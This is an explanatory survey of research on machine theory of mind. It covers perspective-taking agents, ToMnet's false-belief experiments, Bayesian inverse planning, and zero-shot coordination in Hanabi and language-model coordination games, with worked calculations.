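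Almost none of the layouts in this final test could have been new to the agents. With at least 200,000 training episodes and 26,400 starting layouts, the fully egocentric agent had started from each layout more than seven times on average. Its scores show that it mastered this game but provide very little evidence of how it would perform in a different one.

### One layout by hand

In this example, the columns of the five-by-five block are numbered from west to east and its rows from south to north. The dominant is in column 2, row 3, facing east, and the food is in column 4, row 5. The food's column number is higher than the dominant's, so the food is ahead and the dominant can see it. The subordinate should stay away. If the dominant faces west instead, the food is behind it and the subordinate should eat. If the dominant faces north, the rows matter instead of the columns, and it can see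 the food because 5 is higher than 3.

Write D and F for the positions of the dominant and the food, and u for a step of one cell in the direction the dominant is facing. The dominant sees the food when

(F − D) · u > 0

or ≥ 0, if level cells count as visible. In the example F − D is (2, 2). Facing east, u is (1, 0) and the product is 2. Facing west, u is (−1, 0) and the product is −2.

The subordinate therefore needs only the dominant's position and orientation, the food's position, and one comparison between them to tell whether the dominant can see the food. It never has to work out what else the dominant can see or how the scene looks from the dominant's position. An agent that did reconstruct the dominant's view would get the same answer and earn no extra reward.

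The subordinate doesn't need to treat the dominant as an agent. If the dominant were replaced by a lamp that lit the half of the grid in front of it, and eating lit food carried a 1,000-point penalty, the same network with the same training would learn the same behaviour. This dominant never goes for the food or acts on anything it has seen, so the subordinate has no behaviour to predict.

Labash and colleagues also examined the trained networks with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. In three of the four kinds of agent, the probe could reliably predict whether the dominant saw the food. Its accuracy rose through the layers, peaked by the memory layer and dropped slightly near the output. This suggests that the networks computed this information layer by layer.

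But any network that predicts its own reward well has to do that, because V(s) should be high when the food is safe and slightly negative when it is not. The probe would succeed just as well on an agent trained with the lamp. Labash and colleagues also did not change the internal activity to test whether the agent's choice changed with it, so the probe does not show whether the agents used the information in the form it detected.

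### "Level 0"

Labash and colleagues write that their agent probably did not reconstruct the dominant's view, had no pressure to do so, and relied on simpler cues. They had claimed more in the preprint, where they defined perspective taking as taking another agent's point of view and said that their tests required it. In the published paper, they defined it as taking into account what the other agent knows, and said that the tests required "some aspects" of it. The new definition fits the game no better, because the reward does not depend on anything the dominant knows beyond what is in front of it at the moment.

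They point out that chimpanzees and children solve level 1 tasks without being taught them, while the agent had practised one game over and over. They therefore call its ability "level 0", defined as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training". The label is a fair warning against comparing the agent's scores with a chimpanzee's, but it describes how the agent learned its behaviour, not what the agent represents. Long training could still give an agent a rich model of its rival, and an agent that learned quickly might have picked up only a shallow rule.

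They also consider the objection that the agent learned only a coordinate transformation, which re-expresses the food's position relative to the dominant. They reply that the parietal cortex and hippocampus carry out such transformations in mammals, and that these transformations support basic perspective taking in mammals too. That may well be so, but it makes the transformation only one part of perspective taking. The layout above suggests that the agent could manage with even less, since comparing two columns or two rows was enough.

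### Walls, memory and unfamiliar cases

For future work, Labash and colleagues propose tasks that depend on whether the other agent saw the food earlier and what it is attending to, as well as tests without long training on the same task. They also acknowledge that their game lacked the obstacles used in the chimpanzee experiments.

The simple comparison would fail if there were obstacles. If the dominant is again in column 2, row 3, facing east, and the food is in column 4, row 5, a wall in column 3, row 4 would hide the food even though it is still ahead of the dominant. The subordinate would then have to trace a line of sight. This geometry is harder, but the same calculation would find the shadows cast by a lamp, so an agent that copes with walls may have learned only which cells are dangerous.

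The problem changes more when it depends on what the dominant saw earlier, because the current layout doesn't show that the dominant missed a move of the food. The subordinate has to remember what the dominant saw, as chimpanzees seemed to do when they held back because a rival had watched the food being hidden. A tester would also have to leave some kinds of sequence out of training, or the agent could simply learn the right response to each.

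Labash had started with a harder game in his 2017 master's thesis, *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Solve Perspective-Taking Task*. It included a wall and a dominant agent that searched for the food and ran to it. The subordinate agent had no memory layer. It lost 100 points whenever it came within a step or two of the dominant, so the penalty depended on distance and not on what the dominant could see.

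Labash then tested 614 trained models on 12 set scenes with a motionless dominant, and only 11 passed. He picked the one that finished the scenes in the fewest steps. It wandered in loops in several scenes, and in one it avoided visible food with no dominant in sight, although he had described eating as the right choice there. The 11 successes are also hard to interpret because he used the same 12 scenes both to select the models and to measure their ability. The much higher scores of 2020 came from a setup with a memory layer, no wall and a dominant that stood still.

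*The SocialAI School* (2023) has a similar game with walls, in which an agent must eat an apple while out of a peer's sight. The walls give the peer's field of view an irregular shape, but the agent can sometimes succeed using information unrelated to the peer. *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (2021) describes a robot system that explicitly predicts its opponent's view and uses the prediction to plan. The designers built in this prediction step, which Labash's agent could do without, so the robot's success would not show that an agent can learn to do this from reward alone.

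The most thorough simulation of the food contest is Standoff, which follows a design that Penn and Povinelli published in 2007 to improve on the chimpanzee experiments. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, describes three stages in which the subject learns to fetch food alone, learns to give way to a dominant, and then faces at least eight scenarios that vary what the dominant has seen. The scripted opponents remember where they saw food and act on that memory, so unlike the dominant in the 2020 game, they do something the subject can predict.

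In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) trained networks on this game with supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, giving them the correct choice for each training trial. A large treat and a small one go into two of five boxes and may then move, while a screen sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent is closer to the boxes, so it gets there first if both choose the same one.

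Suppose the large treat is put in box 1 behind the screen and the small one in box 2 in full view, and the two are then swapped behind the screen. The opponent knows only about the small treat and expects it to be in box 2, which now holds the large one. The player should therefore settle for the small treat in box 1. A rule such as "if the opponent missed the large treat, take it" gives the wrong answer.

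A network with a memory but no special component for modelling other minds got at least 97 per cent right on the kinds of trial it had trained on. Michelson and colleagues then trained networks on all the trials without an opponent, plus trials in which the opponent knew where both treats were. These networks did not generalise well to ignorant or mistaken opponents. They did well on unfamiliar trials where the same size of treat was usually the right choice, and badly on the rest. Michelson and colleagues concluded that their networks tend to learn "shallow mechanical patterns".

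The training may partly explain the failure. A network trained only against fully informed opponents can get every training trial right with the rule "if there is an opponent, take the small treat", and it has no evidence of what an ignorant opponent would do. A chimpanzee has had years of experience with rivals that miss things before it takes the test.

Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, dealt with this by adding simple trials with ignorant opponents to the training. They also divided the task into parts, including what the opponent sees, what it believes and which box it will choose. The system made no mistakes when every part used hand-written rules. They then replaced parts with neural networks to find out which networks would also work on unfamiliar trials.

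The system did worst when a network had to judge when the opponent's view was blocked. Trained only on the simpler trials, it chose correctly on 40 to 52 per cent of the complex trials, which included every trial with a mistaken opponent. Guessing among five boxes would give 20 per cent. Networks that handled the player's own perception carried over almost perfectly to the complex trials. Judging what the other agent can see, the weak step here, was the one that Labash's agent had mastered in its simpler world.

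Michelson and colleagues also had the system use one network for both itself and its opponent, so that whatever it learned about its own seeing and believing would apply to the other agent too. The goggles test checks for much the same ability in apes. Sharing the network brought no consistent improvement. One difficulty is that the player sees every event, so it has no experience of missing one. When the researchers randomly blocked its view during training to give it that experience, the part that registers treats improved, but the other parts did not improve consistently.

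## A neural network that predicts agents with false beliefs

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that observes other agents moving around a maze and predicts what each will do next. Unlike the agent that Labash and colleagues trained, ToMnet does not act itself.

The mazes are grids of 11 by 11 cells with a few walls, four coloured objects and a star. An agent scores a point for reaching the star and another for then reaching its favourite object. Touching any of the other three objects ends the episode and scores nothing. Rabinowitz and colleagues first trained the agents, which are also neural networks, by reinforcement learning. ToMnet then has to predict the behaviour of agents it has not encountered before, given a few episodes of each one's behaviour.

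### From past episodes to a prediction

ToMnet has three parts. The character net summarises how an agent behaved in the past. It turns the record of each past episode, τⱼ, into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

e_char = Σⱼ f(τⱼ)

In the false-belief experiment, the network reads four of an agent's past episodes and summarizes them in eight numbers. These numbers could capture, for example, that the agent likes blue and sees only nearby cells.

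The mental state net summarises the current episode up to the previous step:

e_mental = g(τ_now, e_char)

This summary is much larger, with 32 numbers for every cell of the maze, so it has room to record where the objects were when the agent passed them.

The prediction net combines both summaries with the current scene, x, and gives a probability for each of the five possible actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put), written π(a | x, e_char, e_mental). It also predicts which object the agent will end up with and which cells it will visit. Training compares these predictions with what the agent did. For actions, the penalty is −log of the probability ToMnet gave to the action the agent took.

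Rabinowitz and colleagues measured what each summary contributes, using a group of agents that included some with no sight and some with no memory. On new agents, the average action penalty was 1.12 with neither summary, 0.86 with the character summary alone, 0.98 with the mental summary alone, and 0.73 with both. A penalty of 1.12 means the network typically assigned the true action a probability of 0.33, and a penalty of 0.73 means a probability of 0.48. Guessing at random would give 0.20.

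They also gave ToMnet the wrong agent's mental summary, which raised the penalty from 0.73 to 1.20, worse than having no summaries. This simple causal intervention shows that the predictions depend on the mental summary. But it replaces the whole summary at once, so it can't show which of its contents matter.

### Swaps that the agent may not see

To give the agents false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues built mazes in which the four objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly changing places each time an agent stepped on the star. The agents in the main experiment had a memory and saw only a five-by-five window centred on themselves, so they could not notice a change more than two cells away. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including every swap.

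Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 others. They made each set from only ten trained networks, relabelling the colours to get four agents from each network.

Their version of the Sally and Anne test had four steps:

1. An agent that prefers blue sees the blue object.
2. The experimenters force it along a path that leads away from the object to the star.
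3. When it reaches the star, the objects either swap or stay where they are.
4. ToMnet predicts the agent's next step.

A longer path takes the blue object's original cell out of the agent's sight. The measure is how much the swap reduces the probability of turning back towards that cell:

reduction = [π(back | no swap) − π(back | swap)] / π(back | no swap) × 100%

If an agent turns back with probability 0.8 when nothing has moved and 0.2 after a swap, the swap has reduced the probability by 75 per cent. An agent that did not see the swap should show no reduction.

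The real agents behaved this way. A swap within two cells made them much less likely to turn back, and a swap farther away made no difference. ToMnet's output followed the same pattern, so Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that it predicted that agents would persist with plans based on false beliefs.

They then checked this in ordinary mazes, where the agents chose their own paths. They let each agent run until it reached the star, kept the episodes in which it had already seen its favourite object, and compared its next action with and without a swap. Here they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities P and Q are:

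D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different.

ToMnet correctly predicted that agents respond more to nearby swaps than to distant ones. It also predicted that an agent that missed a swap would correct its course later. However, it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agent's next step, but they had none. Its predictions for an agent that had not seen a swap were partly based on its own information about the swap, which is a mild egocentric error. The pattern was clearer when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents with windows of different sizes, so that it had to infer from past behaviour how far each agent could see.

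In a control experiment, ToMnet was trained without any swaps, yet its predictions on the swap test had the same general pattern as before. The pattern therefore didn't depend on examples of how agents behave after swaps.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also wanted ToMnet to output what an agent believes. They trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' movements. It predicted that agents would report outdated locations after swaps they had missed. This output resembles an attributed belief, but ToMnet does not use it to predict what the agent will do. It computes the belief and the action as separate outputs from the same internal activity.

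### Help that an ordinary agent does not get

ToMnet always receives the whole scene as input. It can represent an agent that has less information than it does, but it never encounters an agent that has information it lacks. An agent in the maze would encounter both. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave an observer with limited sight to future work.

It also learns from a correct answer to every prediction. This is fairly realistic for actions, since anyone who watches an agent can wait to see what it does. The belief reports are a bigger advantage, because people rarely get a full account of where someone else believes every object is. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that training on such reports would scale. The network also needed a lot of training, with 32 million examples in two million batches of 16.

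Finally, ToMnet only has to predict what another agent will do, not act on the prediction. An agent competing for the blue object would have to use the rival's outdated belief to predict where the rival will go, and its own up-to-date belief to decide where to go itself.

### A belief, or a rule about distance

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that deep networks can often pass tests of theory of mind by using shortcuts. They suggest that a network could pass the false-belief experiment by using a combination of positions and distances. They make the same criticism of the food-contest agent that several of them had helped to build. They describe these as potential shortcuts and say they have not shown that any network used them.

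The control without swaps rules out the simplest version of this criticism, that ToMnet memorised what agents do after a swap. But ToMnet could still have learned a rule about distance, that whatever lies outside an agent's window has no effect on its next step. During ordinary training, it sees many agents that have not yet found their favourite object, and these agents move in the same way wherever the object is.

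An observer that ignores everything outside the agent's window would do well on both measures, because they only compare predictions with and without a swap. When the swap is far away, this observer makes the same prediction in both cases and gets a perfect score of zero, even if it doesn't predict that the agent will go back for the blue object. The benefit of the mental summary suggests that ToMnet does more than this, since the summary is the only part that carries information about earlier steps in the episode. But that benefit was averaged over all kinds of behaviour, not measured for swaps specifically.

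New test cases could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose an agent wants the blue object, which moves from cell A to cell B. The table shows where each kind of observer would expect the agent to go.

| Held-out case | Uses only what is near the agent now | Uses where blue last was within two cells of the agent | Tracks belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has never been near the blue object | no particular place | no particular place | no particular place |
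| Agent saw blue at A, and the move happens far away | no particular place | A | A |
| The same, but the agent then passes A, finds blue gone and walks on | no particular place | A | anywhere but A |
| Agent saw blue at A, then blue moves to B behind a screen, with both cells still near the agent | B | B | A |

The first two rows compare an ignorant agent with a misled one. Rabinowitz and colleagues excluded ignorant agents by keeping only episodes in which the agent had seen its favourite object. The last row matters because distance alone determines what these agents see, so an observer does not need to distinguish "near" from "visible". For the test to be fair, the observer would first have to watch agents in environments that have screens but no swaps behind them.

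A sceptic could still write a longer rule that fits all four rows. Aru and colleagues think every task has this problem, because none unambiguously requires theory of mind. They point out that children do not learn theory of mind by practising the Sally and Anne test, which only assesses an ability they acquired elsewhere. They recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many different tasks, then using probes to find the parts of the network that carry information about other agents. They also recommend removing those parts to see whether performance drops.

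This would show which parts the network relies on, but it may not settle what those parts represent. A network that follows the rule in the third column also needs to store where the blue object was, so it would also fail if an experimenter removed that information. The experimenter would have to change the stored location instead of removing it, and check whether the predictions change as they should across many situations, including ones where the rule and the belief lead to different places.

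In *ToM4AI 2025*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin make a stronger claim about shortcuts. They built a related network, ToMnet-N, which predicted agents' paths accurately in a false-belief test. They attribute its success mainly to pattern recognition, helped by exposure to false-belief scenarios in about 10 per cent of its training. That exposure can't explain the 2018 result, because the original network made similar predictions with no swaps in training. ToMnet-N also leaves out the mental state net, so it may solve the task differently.

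### Working backwards from a plan

A Bayesian model avoids the question of whether a belief is represented, because its designer puts the belief in. The model starts with a planner, a procedure that works out what an agent would do given a goal and a belief. It then runs the planner for every combination of goal and belief and favours the combinations that best explain what the agent did. This is called inverse planning. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, base it on a principle of rationality, the expectation that agents choose sensible means to their goals. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, infer what an agent wants, what it believes and what it has perceived all at once. The rule is

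P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

For example, suppose a blue object was to an agent's left and a pink one to its right, and the two have just changed places. An observer saw the swap but does not know whether the agent did. From past episodes, the observer estimates an 80 per cent chance that the agent wants the blue object. It also assumes a 50 per cent chance that the agent saw the swap, and a 90 per cent chance that the agent will step towards where it believes the object it wants is. The agent then steps left.

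| Agent wants | Saw the swap? | Prior probability | Probability of stepping left | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | yes | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Blue | no | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Pink | yes | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Pink | no | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that the agent missed the swap rises from 0.50 to 0.74, while the probability that it wants blue stays at 0.80.

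An observer that assumed everyone had seen the swap would use only the "yes" rows. It would compare 0.04 with 0.09 and conclude that the agent probably wants pink, with only a 31 per cent chance that it wants blue. This egocentric error about the agent's knowledge would cause an error about the agent's goal. An observer that could tell from the agent's position that the agent had missed the swap would use only the "no" rows and be 97 per cent sure that the agent wants blue.

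These models agree well with human judgement. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) compared one model's judgements with those of people who watched a character move among food trucks that were sometimes absent or out of view. Later work by the same group also tested models that infer mental states directly from visible cues. These predicted less accurately than the full model, according to *Knowing me, knowing you*, an article on theory of mind in AI.

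The weakness of the approach is that someone has to list the possible goals and beliefs and supply a planner that fits the agents. In the mazes of Rabinowitz and colleagues, the four objects and the star can each be in any of 121 cells or absent. That makes 122⁵, or about 27 billion, combinations, including those in which items share a cell. ToMnet's belief output needs only 610 numbers because it treats each item separately.

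The assumption of rationality can also be wrong. Some of the agents in the ToMnet experiments had no memory and explored by following walls. ToMnet's summaries separated those that kept to the left-hand wall from those that kept to the right, a difference that Rabinowitz and colleagues had not known about. A Bayesian model would have missed this difference unless its designer had thought to include wall-following.

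### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Bayesian and logical models are still common. A systematic review cited in *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025) found that such formal methods made up 65 per cent of computational approaches to theory of mind. It's hard to say which approach works better because, according to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), few studies compare them directly.

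Some researchers now use a language model to list the possibilities. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham had GPT-4o propose 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimate how likely each action was under each hypothesis. They then combined the estimates arithmetically using Bayes' rule. In their test, the diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one that is out of sight, finds it closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most and did not know the restaurant was closed.

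The combined system gave this explanation a probability of 48.4 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent when GPT-4o answered directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, the combined system gave the same explanation only 0.3 per cent. Two other methods, which prompted the model to reason or reflect in several steps, increased its confidence that the diner preferred Chinese food. They based this on where the diner ended up and did not account for what the diner had known on the way.

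Researchers have also built ToMnet-style networks into agents that act, as Rabinowitz and colleagues had called for. *ToMCAT* (2025) reuses ToMnet's three parts to predict teammates. It adds the observing agent's own profile as an input, because teammates respond to what the observer does. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a related network in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. It trains the network on labelled intentions, such as being about to pick up an onion, so the network does not have to represent what a partner believes.

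Other recent work still tests beliefs directly. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) trained a network to judge which container an agent thinks an object is in, then tested it on beliefs about beliefs, which it had not been trained on. The network was right almost every time on the trained questions. With three containers, where guessing would give 33 per cent, it averaged 56 to 79 per cent on what one agent thinks another believes, and 46 to 69 per cent with one further level. This is better evidence than a high score on familiar questions, but the network may be combining beliefs or using a rule that often gives the same answer. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses a grid world to test language models that also take in images, pairing each false-belief episode with a true-belief one.

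*ToM2Vec* (2026) adapts the Sally and Anne test to the game Overcooked. An observer watches two players in a kitchen with eight cupboards, and one player leaves and can no longer see what happens. Closed cupboards hide their contents, so the observer can't tell where an item is from the current scene. The system was better than the comparison methods at recognising beliefs that no longer matched the kitchen. In a separate test, as a partner walked towards the dishes, the system raised its estimate that the partner planned to get dishes and lowered its estimate for onions.

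## Cooperating with a partner who has different information

ToMnet's input always included the whole maze, so it never had to predict an agent that had information it lacked. Players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five people, always have to do this, because they hold their cards facing outwards and each can see everyone's cards except their own.

The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. The team builds a stack for each colour, starting with the 1, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. The team shares a small supply of hints, and the game ends once the team has played three cards that fit no stack.

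### What one hint conveys

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) gives a simple example. The team has played the red 1 and the red 2, and a player has just drawn the red 3. Her partner tells her the card is a 3, and she plays it without being told its colour.

Her partner had to consider what she knows. She cannot see the card, although he can, and no earlier hint has told her what it is. If one had, he would be wasting this hint. She can see the stacks, so she can work out that a red 3 would fit. He can derive all of this from the rules and the game so far. But he also needs her to treat the hint as a request to play the card, although the rules don't make it one.

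Taken literally, the hint tells her only that the card is a 3. Suppose that no other colour has reached 2 and that she can see no other 3s. Two of the ten 3s in the deck are red, so there is a 20 per cent chance that her card fits, and playing it would be a bad gamble. To do better, she has to consider why he gave this hint. If he points out nine in ten of the 3s that she could play and one in ten of those she could not, Bayes' rule gives

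P(red | hint) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

If he instead mostly points out 3s that she should keep for later, the probability is only 0.03. The cards, the hint and everything the two players can see are the same in both cases, so his habits alone determine whether she should play the card or keep it.

### Agents that learn a private code

Programs usually learn Hanabi through self-play, which means training with copies of themselves. To find out whether they can also play with strangers, researchers use cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. For two runs A and B, the cross-play score is

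XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Here J is the average game score, and A₁ and A₂ are the agents from run A in the first and second players' seats. The self-play score is J(A₁, A₂). *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) treats a large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first.

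Agents can score far lower with unfamiliar partners than with those they trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 two-player agents with what was then a leading method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

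Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. A pair that practises together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Strangers should both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out without agreeing on it beforehand.

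Their training method, other-play, applies this idea to Hanabi by shuffling the colours separately for each player in every practice game. If "blue" to one player is "green" to the other, the two cannot give blue hints a secret meaning. Formally, the method looks for the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a random relabelling of the colours and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. With other-play, cross-play rose from 2.52 to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the agents also had to predict, as an extra training task, whether their own cards were playable. However, one agent learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that survives any shuffling of the colours.

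Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, got better results from an ordinary training method by raising its entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for spreading its choices more evenly across the available actions. With a small bonus, an accident early in training can grow into a code that both copies of the agent rely on. A larger bonus makes agents slower to commit to one signal when another would work equally well. After training, the agents always take the action to which their policy gives the highest probability. Forkel and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised version of this training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy.

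| Training | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, standard method | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same, with other-play | 2 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| The same, with other-play and card prediction | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Forkel and colleagues, small entropy bonus | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| The same, large bonus | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Small bonus | 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| Large bonus | 3 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
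| Small bonus | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Large bonus | 4 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

The method did not work well in Yokai, another cooperative game, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn to play.

### Knowing what a partner sees, and knowing its habits

In Hanabi, it is no harder to work out what a stranger knows than what a familiar partner knows. Both see every hand but their own and have heard the same hints, so they differ only in their habits. Two strangers who kept track of what the other knew could therefore still identify a card without a prearranged code, by naming both its colour and its number.

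Agents can score well without conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes three-player agents that use none and averaged 20.52 points in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play. The three-player agents that Forkel and colleagues trained with a small entropy bonus fell to 3.57 in cross-play. Those agents had learned to respond to particular partners' signals, and whatever they had learned about their partners' knowledge was not general enough to help them with anyone else.

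Agents that score well in self-play but worse with unfamiliar partners may still have represented some of what a partner knew. An agent can be right about what its partner has seen and still lose points because the partner misreads its hints. The drop in score shows only that an agent can play almost perfectly in self-play without a model of its partner's knowledge that works whoever the partner is.

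A high cross-play score does not show that an agent models what its partner knows, either. The larger entropy bonus led separate training runs to develop compatible habits, so a partner from another run already used nearly the same signals. It gave the agents no new information about their partners.

To learn how an agent would do with a real stranger, researchers therefore have to vary the partner more. Wolski and colleagues varied details of the training program, such as the learning rate schedule and the number of network layers, as independent engineers might. In Yokai, agents trained with other-play averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version of the program and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The similar scores are reassuring about cross-play as a measure, but all of the agents were trained with the same basic method.

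Partners that play like people are a harder test. The convention-free agents from *Off-Belief Learning* averaged 13.10 points in teams that included a bot trained to imitate human players, slightly more than the 12.18 for other-play agents. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, although the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained identically except for the random numbers used.

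Experienced human players have conventions too. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released 1,858 two-player games from a website whose players learn a shared set of strategies. These games averaged 23.37 points. Because the players share conventions, their high scores are no purer a measure of perspective taking than the agents' scores. Dizdarević and colleagues still described cooperation with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as an unsolved challenge. To make it cheaper to study, they used more than 100,000 human games to train agents that stand in for human players.

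An agent can also learn a new partner's code as they play. Ni and colleagues built a small game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, Bob guesses the number, and the game then reveals it. There are 24 ways to match the letters to the numbers, but once Bob has seen what three of the letters mean, he can work out the fourth. As the number of Alices in training grew, a single Bob trained with all of them tended to settle on a compromise, and a system that chose among specialised Bobs did better. Bob has to learn Alice's habits, but he doesn't have to track changes in what she knows, because she always knows the number.

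### Language models as partners

Language models can play Hanabi without practising first, because they can read the rules and probably encountered strategy advice in training. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Ramesh and colleagues let a team that ran out of lives keep its points, whereas it would score zero under the rules Dizdarević and colleagues use. The models tested, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind those available in late 2026.

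Ramesh and colleagues varied how much help the models got in tracking what players knew. When the prompt did not include what partners already knew about their own cards, the models gave redundant hints. They had no record of earlier turns from which to work out what partners knew, so this was not exactly an egocentric error. In another version, the models kept their own notes on what each player could have deduced. Four of the best models then scored about 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than when the game software supplied the deductions. Tracking knowledge was evidently difficult for them, although they also had to track where the cards were.

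Teams that mixed two models did not collapse as mismatched reinforcement-learning agents do. Ramesh and colleagues put one copy of Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 with its own copies, in teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those two averages. Models that have never practised together have had no chance to develop a private code, which may be why their scores fall less when they change partners. Ramesh and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it comes from a single pair of models.

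Results from a much smaller game are less encouraging. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob can guess which it is. Alice can signal to Bob by leaving a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself. She can also end the game, which earns the team 1 point. A correct guess from Bob earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If he declines to guess, the team earns half a point.

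Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice uses the light and Bob guesses, the result depends on the probability p that he reads the signal as she intends:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Using the light earns more than 5 on average only if p is above 0.75. With a stranger, "on means cat" is no more likely than "on means dog", so p is about 0.5 and using the light earns nothing on average. Alice should therefore pay to remove the wall.

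Hayler and colleagues told the models they would be playing with other models, but most pairs scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that neither code was inherently better but chose "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on means dog" as the natural convention. Each model acted as if its partner would make the same arbitrary choice.

This looks like an egocentric error, but the models' choices were also inconsistent. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent of the time when the prompt included the fact that Bob was an identical copy of it. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy without this information, but they too became less likely to remove the wall with it.

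Newer models do not consistently do better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues caution that the game cannot show whether models reason poorly about a partner's beliefs or fail to notice that the players share no convention. When they gave both players the same written principles of coordination, models consistently chose the safe option. This solves the practical problem through advance agreement, much as a shared training method does for Hanabi agents.

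### Four words and three states of knowledge

The Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task tests more directly whether a model takes its partner's knowledge into account. A Schelling point is an option that people can all choose without communicating because it stands out. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) give two copies of a language model different professions and the same four words, in random order. The copies cannot communicate, and they win if they pick the same word.

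In one scenario, Player 1 is a tailor, Player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". "Fabric" fits the tailor, "scalpel" fits the surgeon, "stitches" fits both, and "bicycle" fits neither. The players learn from the prompt what each of them knows. This information changes between conditions, while the words stay the same.

If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions, neither has more reason to expect "fabric" than "scalpel", and choosing either word would favour one player arbitrarily. Both should choose "stitches", because it relates to both professions.

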